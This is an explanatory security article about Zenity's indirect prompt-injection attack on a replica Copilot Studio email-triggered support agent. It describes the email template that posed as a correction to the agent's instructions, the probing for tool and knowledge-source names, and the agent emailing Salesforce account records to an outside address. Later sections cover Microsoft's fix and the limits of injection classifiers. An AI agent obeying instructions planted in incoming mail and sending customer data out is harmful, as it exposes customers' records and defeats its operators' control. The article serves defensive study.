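# How Copilot Studio customer-service agents were made to email customer records to attackers

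## How a Copilot Studio agent answers email and looks up customers

Microsoft Copilot Studio is a low-code platform on which organisations build AI agents. An agent is a language model with instructions, data and tools, which chooses and carries out the steps of a task. A customer-service agent can read email sent to a support address, look up the sender in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, and reply. The CRM is the database of customers and accounts, which many firms keep in Salesforce or Microsoft's Dynamics 365. In early 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity built a copy of an agent that Microsoft had showcased with the consultancy McKinsey, and got customer records out of it by sending it email. They did this without stealing a password, and their emails went through the agent the same way a customer's question would.

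Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent the maker. *Inside Copilot Studio*, a study by the security company BeyondTrust, describes the parts a maker puts together. Written instructions give the model its goal. Knowledge sources are the files, sites and databases that the agent may search. Tools are the operations it can call, such as fetching Salesforce records or sending an email. Topics are structured pieces of conversation, a holdover from when the product was called Power Virtual Agents and ran scripted chatbots. People talk to the finished agent through channels such as Teams or Slack.

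At first, an agent started work only when somebody typed something to it. On 21 October 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced agents that would start by themselves in response to events in other systems, and promised a public preview at its Ignite conference that November. *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, D365Hub's repost of the company's notice to administrators, dates general availability to 24 March 2025 and lists a newly received email among the events that could start an agent.

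### From the inbox to the payload

Suppose a customer, Anna Berg, emails a company's support address to ask when order 4471 will arrive. Her email goes to an Outlook inbox. The agent's maker has attached an event trigger to that inbox, a setting that starts the agent when something happens, without a user asking. Microsoft teaches this setup to beginners in a workshop module called *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*.

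The trigger uses a small workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service. The workflow detects the new email, puts information about it in a message called the payload, and sends that to the agent. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the payload is plain text or JSON (a common format for structured data) and can carry instructions as well as information. The maker decides which fields of the email to include and may add directions for handling this kind of event, while Anna Berg writes the text in the subject and body fields.

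Microsoft's *Mission 10*, a training exercise in which the learner builds an IT helpdesk agent, shows most clearly how closely the two kinds of text sit together. The event is a new ticket in a SharePoint list, but the mechanism is the same. The first version of the payload contains, in order, a line announcing the ticket, the ticket's contents, an instruction to use a particular tool, and a sentence marked "IMPORTANT" telling the agent not to wait for user input. All of this goes into one message field.

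Later in the exercise, the learner replaces the raw contents with a formula that produces labelled lines giving the submitter, their email address, and the ticket's title, description, priority and number. This gives the model the submitter's real address, but the labels are ordinary text, like the values, and the formula only joins the two with line breaks. If someone typed a line into the description that began "Submitted By Email:" and gave a different address, the message would contain two such lines, with nothing in the format to mark which one is genuine.

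### The plan, the lookup and the reply

Event triggers work only in agents that use generative orchestration, where a language model decides which tools and data to use. Microsoft says a planner driven by the model turns a message or an event into an ordered list of steps for the software to execute. When an event starts the run, according to Microsoft, the planner uses the event data, the trigger's instructions and the agent's general instructions.

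For Anna Berg's email, the plan might be to search the delivery policy, fetch order 4471 from the CRM and send a reply. The maker need not have written that sequence, but did choose which tools the agent has, and the agent cannot use any others. The model picks among them by matching the task against their names and descriptions, which it reads as hints rather than testing as fixed conditions. Microsoft's advice on which matters more is a little inconsistent. Its architecture guide puts names first, while its training unit *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* calls the description the most important factor.

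(In 2026 Microsoft added a second engine for running agents, meant for longer chains of reasoning, in which the agent can revise its approach as it works. Microsoft's *New and improved* presents it as an alternative to the standard one, which remains available.)

The first step, the knowledge search, is fairly low-risk because the agent can only read from a knowledge source. The model writes a search phrase based on the email, and the search returns passages usually written by the company's own staff. These passages are added to the text the model uses to decide what to do next.

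The CRM lookup matters more because it requires choosing which records to fetch. A tool has inputs that need values before it can run. For a CRM query, these would typically be a type of record (orders, contacts, accounts) and a filter, such as the order number. In the training unit on workflow tools, each input has a setting for how the agent fills it. The default is "Dynamically fill with AI", which means the model extracts a value from its context. Microsoft shows the same default for all mandatory inputs in a separate lab exercise. So unless the maker changes the default, the model reads "4471" in the email and puts it in the filter. It could also enter a different number, or a much broader filter, if the text in its context led it to do so.

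Microsoft caps the data an agent can receive from a workflow at 1 MB per action, which does little to limit how many customer records a single call can return. If each record were 200 characters long, about 5,000 would fit.

So that the agent can reply, the learner in the helpdesk exercise adds Microsoft's ready-made tool "Send an email (V2)" and describes its "To" input as the email address of the person submitting the ticket. The model uses this description to look through the payload for an address that fits. The learner also tells the platform to recognise the value as an email address, but this setting doesn't specify whose address it should be. For the body, the learner describes an acknowledgement and the model writes one. Anna Berg gets the reply because the model correctly works out that it should go to her.

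Makers can take these choices away from the model by switching from the AI setting to "Custom value" and entering a fixed value, a variable or a formula. They can also validate inputs, and Microsoft's example is a rule that limits email recipients to a specific domain. That rule suits an agent that writes only to colleagues, but it is of little use to a support desk whose customers write from many different domains.

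Limiting the agent to replying to the sender of the original email is a better fit, and it would stop the agent from writing to a third party. But a sender could still ask for other people's records and receive them at his own address. To prevent that, the maker also has to restrict the lookup, so that a message from Anna Berg's address can fetch only Anna Berg's orders. That restriction depends on how well the company checks that the email really came from her.

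### Whose permissions the agent uses

The only login used in the agent's run is its maker's. Anna Berg never signs in, whereas on a shop's website her password would determine which orders she could see.

According to Microsoft's documentation, event triggers authenticate with the maker's credentials, and any tool that the agent calls in response to a trigger must use them too. Nobody is present to type a password when an agent works in the background, so someone has to set up the access beforehand. For Salesforce, Microsoft says to press "Sign In" and supply a Salesforce login. From then on, the CRM treats the agent's queries as coming from that login. If it belongs to a sales administrator who can open every account in the company, the agent can too, even while it answers a question about one late parcel. A cautious maker would connect a login with less access, and Microsoft recommends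 giving an agent the least access that its job requires.

Copilot Studio warns makers about these credentials before they publish a triggered agent. Microsoft's concern is that the agent's users might get at data, or prompt actions, through the maker's access. BeyondTrust describes a similar case, in which a Slack bot that answers questions about a project tracker lets guest contractors read information that their own accounts would not show them. BeyondTrust adds that Copilot Studio often selects the maker's credentials by default when someone sets up a tool. Both warnings are about people who can open the agent in a chat channel, but an email trigger also lets anyone who knows the email address reach the agent.

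In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a maker would be able to share a triggered agent with colleagues. Each colleague would supply their own credentials, and the agent would then run on that colleague's behalf. The notice, which Ferreira reposted in *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, gave 2 June 2025 as the date for general availability. Microsoft moved the date to August 2025 in a release plan. More than a year after the first announcement, another notice, which itelio reposted, set 30 July 2026 for a public preview. According to that notice, existing triggers will keep working as they do now. The option therefore changed nothing at the time for agents that companies built in 2025.

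Running the agent on the end user's credentials would not have done much against an outsider anyway. The "end user" in these notices is someone the maker has shared the agent with, who sets it up to run on their own access. Neither Anna Berg nor an attacker has an account in the company's systems, so the agent has no credentials of theirs to use. A successful attack might reach fewer records, because a support clerk's login may open fewer than the maker's, but the attacker's email would still make the agent act with an insider's permissions.

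### Instructions hidden in an email

Microsoft writes in its overview of event triggers that "agents only act based on their author's design and instructions." That is a fair description of how the agent handles Anna Berg's email. But another email could ask about an order and then tell the agent that, before replying, it should fetch the full list of customer accounts and send it to an address given in the message.

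This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it processes. Microsoft calls it a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. The injection is indirect because the attacker does not have to open a chat with the agent and can instead leave text where the agent will read it. One such place is the inbox, which the agent is designed to read. BeyondTrust's list of others includes web pages, uploaded files and tool responses.

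The attack can work because the model plans from a single context, the stretch of text on which it bases its output, and that context contains the maker's general instructions, the directions in the trigger, the tool descriptions and the customer's email. BeyondTrust compares the present state of agents to the old days of SQL injection, when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that problem by passing a customer's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a language model has no separate slot for such input. Developers can put markers around outside text and train a model to give it less authority. This makes attacks harder, but the model only tends to treat the text that way, and an attacker can try another wording.

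Copilot Studio's design makes it even harder to separate the maker's instructions from an attacker's, because the payload is a legitimate place for instructions. A rule telling the model to ignore all instructions in the payload would disable the maker's as well as the attacker's. The helpdesk exercise stresses one sentence with "IMPORTANT" in capital letters, but an attacker can do the same.

Better formatting would not fully solve the problem, because a customer-service agent is supposed to do what customers ask. If Anna Berg writes "please send a copy of the invoice to our bookkeeper as well" and gives an address, she is asking the agent to look up a record and email it to someone other than the sender. The malicious email asks for the same kind of thing. The two requests differ in whether the person asking is entitled to the record, and the email's wording doesn't establish that. It depends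 on accounts and permissions, which an ordinary program can check before it releases anything, if somebody has built that check.

Microsoft screens trigger data and tool outputs with classifiers that estimate whether a text contains an injected instruction and can block the run if it seems to. These estimates can be wrong, and the screening does not limit what the agent can do once a message has passed.

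### Private data, outside text and a way out

An injected instruction is a serious danger when one agent combines private data, text from outsiders and a means of sending data out of the company. An attacker's email can then get the agent to look up customer records and send them to the attacker. Security people call this last step exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation to someone not entitled to it. Removing any one of the three reduces the danger. An agent that answers questions about opening hours from a public web page can follow an injected instruction, but it has no private data to leak. An agent with access to the whole CRM is a much smaller worry if its input comes only from tables that trusted staff maintain, because an outsider has no easy way to insert an instruction. An agent that reads both customer records and strangers' email, but can't send anything out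 of the company, may garble an internal note without sending the records to the attacker.

An agent's means of sending data out can be hard to spot. BeyondTrust gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. An attacker's email tells the assistant to display an image from the attacker's website and to put a password from the inbox in the image's web address. When the user opens the summary, the request for the image sends the password to the attacker. BeyondTrust says this closely resembles EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a related product. The assistant in the example needed no email tool, but the support agent has one, so an attacker can have it email the data directly. The attacker also doesn't need a user to open anything, because the trigger starts the agent. Attacks that need no action by anyone in the victim organisation are called zero-click.

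A support agent needs all three ingredients because its job is to read mail from strangers, look up customers and write back. Some of the standard advice therefore suits it badly. For agents that react to email, Microsoft suggests checking the sender or requiring specific keywords. A company can check senders when its mail comes from a fixed list of suppliers, but a support desk has to accept mail from strangers. An attacker can also include a required keyword as easily as a customer can.

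Other parts of the advice are sounder. Microsoft's architecture guide tells makers not to leave every decision to the AI, and to put irreversible actions, such as processing a payment or deleting a record, into fixed flows that run step by step with no interpretation by the model. Sending customer data to an outside address is surely irreversible too, although the guide mentions sending an email only as an ordinary example of what tools do. A fixed flow could look up the order by the sender's verified address, return only the delivery date, and leave the model to phrase the answer. This gives up much of the flexibility that people use generative orchestration for, though arguably little that Anna Berg needs.

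The remaining safeguard is human review. A maker can set a Copilot Studio tool to require the end user's confirmation before it runs, but the training unit on workflow tools shows this setting off by default, and when an email starts the run, there is no end user present to confirm. A maker can instead add an approval step so that a member of staff sees each message before it goes out, which Microsoft recommends for sensitive actions. The reviewer then has to read the replies carefully enough to notice a wrong address.

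## Early 2025: a test agent emails Salesforce records to an outsider

Zenity took its target from Microsoft's publicity. When Microsoft announced self-starting agents at an event in London in October 2024, one of its examples was an agent that McKinsey was piloting. Microsoft then posted a video about the agent on its YouTube channel, on 22 October according to HubSite 365's *Unlock Autonomous Agent Capabilities with Copilot Studio* (2024).

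ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview* describes the stage demonstration, in which a client emails McKinsey about a possible project. The agent picks out the client's name and company, the nature of the proposal and the timeframe, and compares these with the client's sector and with similar past engagements. It then emails the project details to the most relevant expert in the firm. If the agent has trouble with a step, it passes the case to a person.

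In its announcement, Microsoft called this work client onboarding and said the pilot had shown that lead time could fall by 90 per cent and administrative work by 30 per cent. Zenity calls the same agent a customer-service agent. The attack works the same way under either label, because it needs only an agent that reads email from outside the firm and can look up the firm's dealings with its clients.

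The descriptions also differ on whom the agent writes to. ITPro and Zenity mention only emails to McKinsey's consultants, while Computing's *Microsoft showcases virtual employees as it opens AI tour* adds that the agent replies to incoming messages. This difference matters to the attack because a rule limiting recipients to the firm's own domain would work for an agent that writes only to consultants, but not for one that answers clients.

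At the launch, Microsoft vice president Charles Lamanna told reporters that makers could put limits in the agent's plain-English instructions. His example, as ITPro quotes it, was "never send an email to this address". A rule like that may prevent an accident, but it is weak against a deliberate attack because the attacker can use an address that nobody thought to ban. The rule is also only a written instruction to the model, and the attacker's text may override it.

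### What Zenity copied and what it simplified

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the first half of a two-part account of the attack, describes a "slimmed-down replica" of the McKinsey agent. Zenity named the replica the Customer Service Autonomous Agent and set it up to pass each customer's request to the right employee.

An event trigger started the agent whenever an email arrived in a designated inbox, no matter who sent it. Zenity uploaded a file called "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" as the agent's knowledge source, which matched customer accounts to the employees responsible for them. The agent could look up a customer's details and earlier requests with Salesforce's "Get records" tool, and forward the incoming request to the responsible employee with "Send an email (V2)", the same ready-made tool as in Microsoft's helpdesk exercise. Before attacking the agent, Zenity wrote detailed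 instructions for it and checked that it did its normal job.

The copy therefore had the same basic workflow as the original. An outsider's email started the agent, which looked up the customer and sent an email about the request. According to the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, McKinsey's agent connected to several databases of customer information, whereas the copy had one Salesforce connection and a staff file of about ten rows. Zenity reduced the task of choosing a consultant based on a client's sector and past projects to a lookup in that file.

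Zenity attacked only this copy, not McKinsey's systems, and exposed no real customer's data. Its write-up sometimes blurs the distinction between the two agents. It introduces the copy as inspired by McKinsey's agent, but later says that McKinsey configured its agent to start on any email. Zenity based its description of McKinsey's agent on Microsoft's video, a product demonstration that could easily have left out a sender filter or an approval step. The attack shows that an agent built on this pattern with Copilot Studio's standard parts was vulnerable in early 2025, but McKinsey's own agent may have had further protections.

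According to Zenity, the copy's legitimate emails went to the company's own representatives. It had no need to email anyone outside the company, but nothing in the set-up prevented it from doing so.

### A customer's email posing as a correction

Zenity's four emails all follow the same template. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who wrote up the attack for Zenity, quotes the first two in *A Copilot Studio Story* (2025) and the other two in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (2025).

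Each email opens with an apology for a supposed mistake in the agent's instructions. It then claims that the text that follows is part of those instructions, not the customer's email. The correction appears under a heading in capital letters and has two parts. The first is a question whose answer the agent should include in the email it sends. The second is a new address for the "To" field, at a Russian webmail provider, with a reminder of how important this address is. The email closes by asking the agent not to let the user down and thanking it for being so understanding.

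The opening exploits the fact that the maker's directions and a customer's words can both arrive in the payload as ordinary text. A person would find the claim absurd, because an employer does not correct a clerk's instructions by writing to the customer-service address and apologising for the mix-up.

The agent normally receives a message, looks something up and sends an email. The attacker's template does not tell it to abandon this task or break a rule. It changes only what the email contains and who receives it, which probably helped the attack because the agent still follows its usual steps.

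The attacker's address ended up in the "To" field, so the copy's settings must have let the model fill that field from the text it had read, which is Copilot Studio's default for a tool's inputs. If Zenity had fixed the recipient, or limited recipients to the company's own domain, the attacker's email might still have caused the model to send a message, but it would have gone to an employee.

The effect of the rest of the wording is less clear, because Sharbat does not compare the template with versions that leave out the apology or the thanks. Sharbat also gives no count of failed attempts. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so the four successful emails show that the attack could work, but not how often. Even a fairly low success rate can still be useful to an attacker, since sending another email takes almost no effort.

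### The first two emails: what the agent has

Zenity starts after an attacker has found the inbox. The attacker does not yet know what the agent can read or do, so they use the first two emails to ask the agent about itself.

In the first email, the attacker asked the agent for the names of all its knowledge sources and told it to find them with "UniversalSearchTool", the internal tool that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge. The agent used its email tool to send the attacker the answer. The reply included the name of the staff file, which was enough to reveal that the company kept a list of who looked after which customer. The attacker would need that exact file name for the third email.

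Getting any reply also showed the attacker that an agent was reading the inbox, would follow instructions in a stranger's email, and would write to whatever address the stranger supplied. Each later email used the same method with a different question.

Zenity Labs presents the name "UniversalSearchTool" as a discovery from the second email, but the first email already uses it. Zenity had presumably learned the name while working with the platform, or had revised the first email after seeing the answer to the second. The four emails as printed are therefore not quite the steps of someone who began with no knowledge of the system. This doesn't weaken the attack much, because the tool is part of Copilot Studio and not specific to one company. An attacker could build his own agent and ask it the same questions.

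The second email is almost identical and asks the agent to list every action it can perform, with names and descriptions. These were already in the planner's context, so the agent didn't need to search for them and only had to call the tool that sends email.

The answer listed "Send-an-email-V2" and "Get-records", the two tools Zenity had connected, along with internal ones such as "UniversalSearchTool". The attacker now had much the same list of tools as the planner. "Get-records" was the useful one for the fourth email, because it let the agent query the company's Salesforce data.

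The leaked file name and list of tools let the attacker request particular data instead of asking general questions. No customer information had left the company yet, and a busy administrator might have considered the leak minor.

### The third and fourth emails: the staff file and the CRM

The third email named "Customer Support Account Owners.csv" and asked for its fields and the rows listing people and the accounts they were responsible for. To answer, the agent had to search its knowledge source and then send an email. A few seconds later, the attacker had the whole file, which had about ten rows in the copy.

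In a real company, a fraudster could use such a file to find out which employee handles a customer's account, then write to that customer in the employee's name. In this attack, the third email mainly showed that the agent would send out the contents of its sources as well as their names. The fourth email used nothing from the file.

In the fourth email, the attacker asked what Salesforce records of type "Account" existed and requested a list with all available information. In Salesforce, an account is normally a company or person that the firm does business with. The agent called "Get records" and emailed the results to the attacker. According to Zenity Labs, the email contained full records: "Dozens, as many as could fit into one email".

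The fourth email, as Sharbat prints it, names Salesforce and a record type but doesn't mention "Get records" or spell out a query, although Zenity describes it as giving the agent specific instructions for using its tools. The planner matched a plain question to the right tool and filled in the inputs, as it would for a legitimate request, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to query a CRM.

The attacker may not need the earlier emails either. Salesforce is a common CRM and "Account" is one of its standard record types, so an attacker could guess both and send the fourth email first. The earlier emails save guesswork, which would matter more at a company with an unusual database. Defenders therefore may not see an attacker probing for tool names before any data leaves.

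The attack was zero-click, and the agent queried Salesforce with its maker's access. The escalation to a person that Microsoft demonstrated in London might not have helped, because it applies when an agent has trouble completing a step, and this agent completed every step without trouble.

Zenity also claims to have bypassed all of Microsoft's security measures, but its test does not support so broad a claim. Zenity had left the inbox open to everyone and, as far as its account shows, had not limited recipients, so the test did not include controls that a more careful maker might have added. Microsoft's default protections did fail, however. Microsoft had told customers in an October 2024 announcement that its responsible AI strategy would reduce risks "such as prompt injection", but a few months later four emails that openly stated their purpose all got through.

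### Did the whole CRM leak?

In its account of the fourth email, Zenity presents evidence of one email with dozens of records, although the heading refers to the company's entire CRM.

The word "entire" best describes the individual records, since the email asked for all available information about each account. Even that may be a slight overstatement, because Microsoft notes that a single Salesforce query can contain only a limited number of fields, and a company that has added hundreds of its own could run into that limit. It doesn't describe the CRM as a whole, because the email requested accounts but not contacts, support cases or sales opportunities, which Salesforce stores as separate types of record. Zenity also doesn't say how many accounts were in its test database, so the dozens could have been all of them or only those that fit.

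Zenity also writes that an agent can leak about 100 rows "in a single iteration", although the staff file in the demonstration had only about ten. Zenity may well have tried larger files, but it shows no such test.

The small file is a poor guide to what would happen with a large one. Copilot Studio retrieves fixed-size passages, or chunks, from a knowledge file, so an agent does not necessarily read the whole file. In May 2026, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum warned that huge tables "split badly across chunks" and advised makers who need a complete set of data to use a workflow or a connector instead. Ten short rows probably fit in one chunk, but a search of a list of 5,000 customers might return only some of the rows. An attacker would then have to ask many different questions to collect the whole list.

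The CRM tool is the better route to bulk data because it runs a query and returns whatever matches. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts in Salesforce and each email brings out 100 of them. The attacker then needs

10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 emails.

If "dozens" means 40 records per email, the number of emails needed rises from 100 to 250. Neither number is large for someone with a script. At one minute per email, 100 emails take an hour and 40 minutes.

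The sum assumes that each email brings back a different hundred accounts, but nothing in Zenity's fourth email ensures this. If the attacker sent it again, the agent would probably fetch much the same records. To get the whole database, the attacker would have to divide the accounts into batches and describe each one, and the model would have to turn each description into a correct filter. Current models are good at that kind of task, but Zenity did not demonstrate it. Batches would overlap or come out uneven, and some emails would fail, so 100 emails is the minimum under these assumptions.

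The sum also assumes that the tools can handle the volume. The connector's call limit is no obstacle, since Microsoft allows 900 calls per connection every 60 seconds and this attack might make 100 in total.

The limit on how much data a connector can return in each response matters more. Microsoft's list of Copilot Studio limits gave it as 450 KB in a March 2026 copy and 5 MB in a June 2026 copy. These figures may not have applied in early 2025, but they give a sense of scale. If a full account record takes 3,000 characters, 450 KB holds about 150 records and 5 MB about 1,700.

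Exceeding such a limit can stop the agent altogether. In *Issues with Copilot Studio connector to Azure AI Search*, Shewale (May 2025) explained an error that makers were seeing. When a search connector returned too much, Copilot Studio stopped processing and reported that the output was too large. If the Salesforce connector behaves the same way, asking for every account at a large company could produce an error and no leak, so an attacker would do better to ask for less. Zenity's request for all accounts may have worked partly because its test database did not contain many.

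Once the records reach the agent, the model has to write them into the body of an email. Language models can produce only a limited amount of text at a time, and 100 records of 3,000 characters each come to 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. This is probably why Zenity got dozens of records rather than thousands. An attacker who asked only for names, email addresses and phone numbers could fit in far more customers. But models can skip rows or garble numbers when copying long lists, so the stolen list might contain mistakes.

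The last assumption is that nobody notices. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary for Microsoft administrators, is pessimistic about this. It admits to an instinctive suspicion of reports by security researchers, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. An administrator could go through the records of an agent's interactions, it argues, but would not know what to look for. It compares the search for one entry in which 500 customer records go to a Russian address with the search for a needle in a haystack. (The 500 is the commentary's own illustration and not a result from Zenity's test.)

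A hundred emails would be easier to find than one, because anyone looking would see many messages going to an address that no employee recognises. The agent's activity log, which Microsoft announced along with the self-starting agents, would list each time the agent ran. But an attacker could spread the emails over several weeks and use several addresses. No customer would complain either, because no real customer would be waiting for a reply.

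A patient attacker could plausibly have copied most of a company's accounts, but Zenity's demonstration falls well short of that. It produced one email with dozens of complete customer records, which would be a reportable data breach at many companies. The attacker could also choose what to ask for, so someone interested in a single large customer would need only one record.

### How MITRE records the exercise

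The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue describes each attack as a series of techniques so that defenders can compare cases. MITRE added Zenity's attack in November 2025 as case study AML.CS0037, "Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio".

The entry lists the case as an exercise, the catalogue's term for a demonstration by researchers. The catalogue uses "incident" for attacks by real adversaries, such as the theft of users' emails through a tampered software package for the email service Postmark. The entry describes the target in Zenity's case as an agent that Zenity built and modelled on McKinsey's, which is more careful than some of Zenity's own phrasing.

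MITRE breaks the attack into 14 steps and starts earlier than Zenity's account. First, the researchers look for support addresses on the target's website and email them to see whether the automatic replies suggest an AI agent. They then write a prompt asking any such agent to reply to an address they choose. When a reply arrives there, they infer that incoming email starts the agent and that the agent has a tool for sending email. In the later steps, they discover the staff file and the Salesforce tool, then get the agent to retrieve data from both and email it out.

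These opening steps plausibly describe how a real attacker would find a target, which Zenity's account leaves out, but it is doubtful that Zenity took them. Zenity had built the agent and connected the inbox itself, so it had no need to search a website for the address, and its posts describe no such search. The entry's date of June 2025 is also too late for the attack. Zenity's first account appeared that month, but Zenity had reported the weakness to Microsoft in February.

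The MITRE ATLAS entry is least reliable on the amount of data. MITRE writes that the agent "retrieves all records from the victim's CRM," which paraphrases Zenity's headline. But Zenity's fourth email asked only for accounts, and Zenity reports dozens of them. MITRE's only references for the case are Zenity's two posts, so the entry doesn't independently confirm a larger leak.

For comparison, another case in the catalogue, AML.CS0039, describes an attack by the security company Cato Networks on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's system for handling support requests. The researchers submitted a ticket with hidden instructions through a public support portal. When a support engineer used an AI assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant collected the details of other tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read.

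Cato's attack involved a different vendor's software and a different AI model from Zenity's, but it also combined private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Cato's attack ran only when an engineer asked the assistant for help, whereas Zenity's ran as soon as the email arrived because a trigger started the agent without anyone asking it to.

### What would carry over to Dynamics 365

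Zenity's published demonstration used Salesforce. Dynamics 365 keeps its customer data in Dataverse, a database service that Copilot Studio agents reach through a different connector.

Most of the attack would be the same against an agent that used Dynamics instead of Salesforce. The inbox, event trigger, knowledge search and email tool don't depend on the CRM. An attacker could send the first two emails unchanged, and the third with at most a new file name. The agent's reply to the second would list a Dataverse tool instead of the Salesforce one. In the fourth, the attacker would ask for Dynamics accounts, since Dynamics also has a standard "Account" record type. The agent would still use its maker's access, but Dataverse's permissions would determine which records that access covers.

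The volume of data could differ because the two connectors divide long results differently. A Microsoft support note describes a customer whose automated workflow returned 512 Dataverse records even though the query set a lower limit. The connector had ignored that limit and fetched a full page, which holds 512 records by default. The note concerns Azure Logic Apps, a related automation service, so an agent that calls the connector directly may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, a maker who limits the number of results to contain the agent could get a much weaker restriction than intended. The attacker would still be unlikely to receive all 512 records in one email, because that is far more than the model is likely to fit.

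Using Dynamics instead of Salesforce probably would not have protected a company from Zenity's attack, since the agent makes its mistake before it touches the CRM. The fourth email might not have worked, though. It worked with Salesforce because the model matched a loosely worded question to the Salesforce tool and filled in the inputs correctly. A Dataverse tool has different inputs and table names, and only a test would show whether the model handles those as easily.

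## April 2025: Microsoft's fix and what it did not cover

Zenity reported the weakness on 21 February 2025 to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives and rates vulnerability reports. According to Zenity Labs' published timeline, Microsoft acknowledged the report on 28 February as case 95474 and confirmed the behaviour on 13 March. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April and closed the case as complete. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that it worked. On 28 April Microsoft awarded Zenity an $8,000 bounty and rated the vulnerability critical, with "information disclosure" as its impact.

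The fix took 62 days, and Zenity credits Microsoft with taking the report seriously. But Microsoft had scheduled the general release of event triggers for 24 March, 11 days after it confirmed the behaviour. If the release went ahead on that date, Microsoft offered all its customers, for a month, a feature that it knew an outsider could exploit by email.

### No CVE, and little from Microsoft

Serious software flaws usually get a number in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue security teams use to track them, but this one probably never did. Zenity's timeline gives no CVE number for it, and two pages that track CVEs for the product, stack.watch's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* and cve.yack.one's *Copilot Studio*, show none for 2025. Both pages count four in total, and the only one later than 2024 is MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which belongs to ShareLeak,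 a later attack through a SharePoint form. A CVE for this flaw could still be missing from both pages if someone filed it under another product's name.

The lack of a CVE is odd because Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers had nothing to install. It did so for EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that EchoLeak received a CVE and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft has not publicly explained why Zenity's finding was treated differently. It may have thought that the result depended too much on how the maker had set up the agent, though that would fit poorly with the critical rating and the bounty.

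Microsoft's fix stopped the reported emails from 24 April onwards, but companies could not tell from it whether someone had sent them similar ones in March. A CVE would have given them a reason to check for earlier attacks. Without an official notice, most customers could have learned of the problem only when Zenity published its posts that summer.

The closest thing to a public statement came on 19 May, 25 days after the fix, when Microsoft (2025) announced new security features for Copilot Studio at its Build conference. Microsoft listed built-in protection against cross-prompt injection attacks as generally available and promised that this protection would ensure malicious inputs or actions "are detected and blocked". The announcement doesn't mention Zenity or the case. Its timing is consistent with Microsoft having switched on a filter in April, but Microsoft could have been preparing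 the feature independently of the case.

### What Zenity knew and what it inferred

Zenity's emails had stopped working, but Microsoft didn't tell the company why. Zenity inferred from its own testing that the fix was mainly a prompt-injection classifier. This is plausible, because Microsoft's documentation describes such classifiers for data from event triggers. But Zenity doesn't describe its tests, and other changes, such as a different model or stricter built-in instructions, could also have made the four emails fail.

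Zenity also writes that Microsoft had "specifically blacklisted" its text, which is a different mechanism from a classifier. A blacklist blocks emails that match stored attacks, so an attacker could get past a simple one by changing a few words. A good classifier might catch the reworded email too, because it can block new emails that sufficiently resemble known attacks. A tester could tell the two apart by sending many reworded emails and counting how many got through, but Zenity gives no such count, so it is unclear how far the fix reached beyond the reported emails.

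Zenity's timeline records "a successful remediation" on 25 April, but the same article warns that prompt injection is still possible. Both statements can be true because the remediation worked for the four emails Zenity had submitted. The title of Zenity's report to Microsoft, however, "Copilot Studio agents vulnerable to prompt injection via triggers", describes a much broader problem.

### How a prompt-injection classifier works

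Microsoft sells a classifier called Prompt Shields to developers building their own AI applications. Copilot Studio's filter may well be the same technology, although Microsoft did not confirm this for the April fix. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Prompt Shields* describes two checks, one for what a user types and one for material from elsewhere, such as documents with hidden instructions. An email that starts an agent is closer to what the second check covers, since its sender is not a user of the agent in the normal sense.

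In a July 2025 article about its defences, Microsoft (2025) writes that it trained Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Developers generally train such a classifier on many texts that people have labelled as harmless or malicious. Training adjusts the classifier until it tends to give malicious texts high scores and harmless ones low scores. It can then score texts it was not trained on.

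As an invented example, suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. Anna Berg's question about order 4471 might score 0.02 and get through, while Zenity's supposed correction to the agent's instructions might score 0.97 and be blocked. Her request to send a copy of an invoice to her bookkeeper might score 0.4, because it asks the agent to send something to a new address. The classifier only measures how much her email resembles an attack and has no information about whether she is entitled to the invoice.

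Lowering the limit to 0.3 would catch more attacks, but it would also block Anna Berg's request about the invoice. At a support desk that receives 1,000 genuine emails a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would leave ten customers a day without an answer. Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists false positives among the drawbacks of such defences.

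For an agent that answers email, this check belongs between the event trigger and the planner. The classifier can score the payload there, and if the score is too high, the run stops before the planner receives the email, so the agent never queries Salesforce or writes a reply. Microsoft also screens what tools return, because an attacker could have planted an instruction in a CRM record or web page that the agent fetches later.

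In July 2026 Microsoft added a prompt injection filter for incoming mail to Defender for Office 365, its email security service. Microsoft (2026) announced that the filter would look for injections including attempts to discover an agent's tools or extract information. Zenity's emails tried to do both. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the service treats such messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them before they reach the mailbox. Only customers on the more expensive plans get the filter.

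A second filter helps by catching emails the first one misses. If each misses 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 10,000 will get past both. But two filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same emails, so the second adds much less.

### Marking untrusted text and limiting what the agent can do

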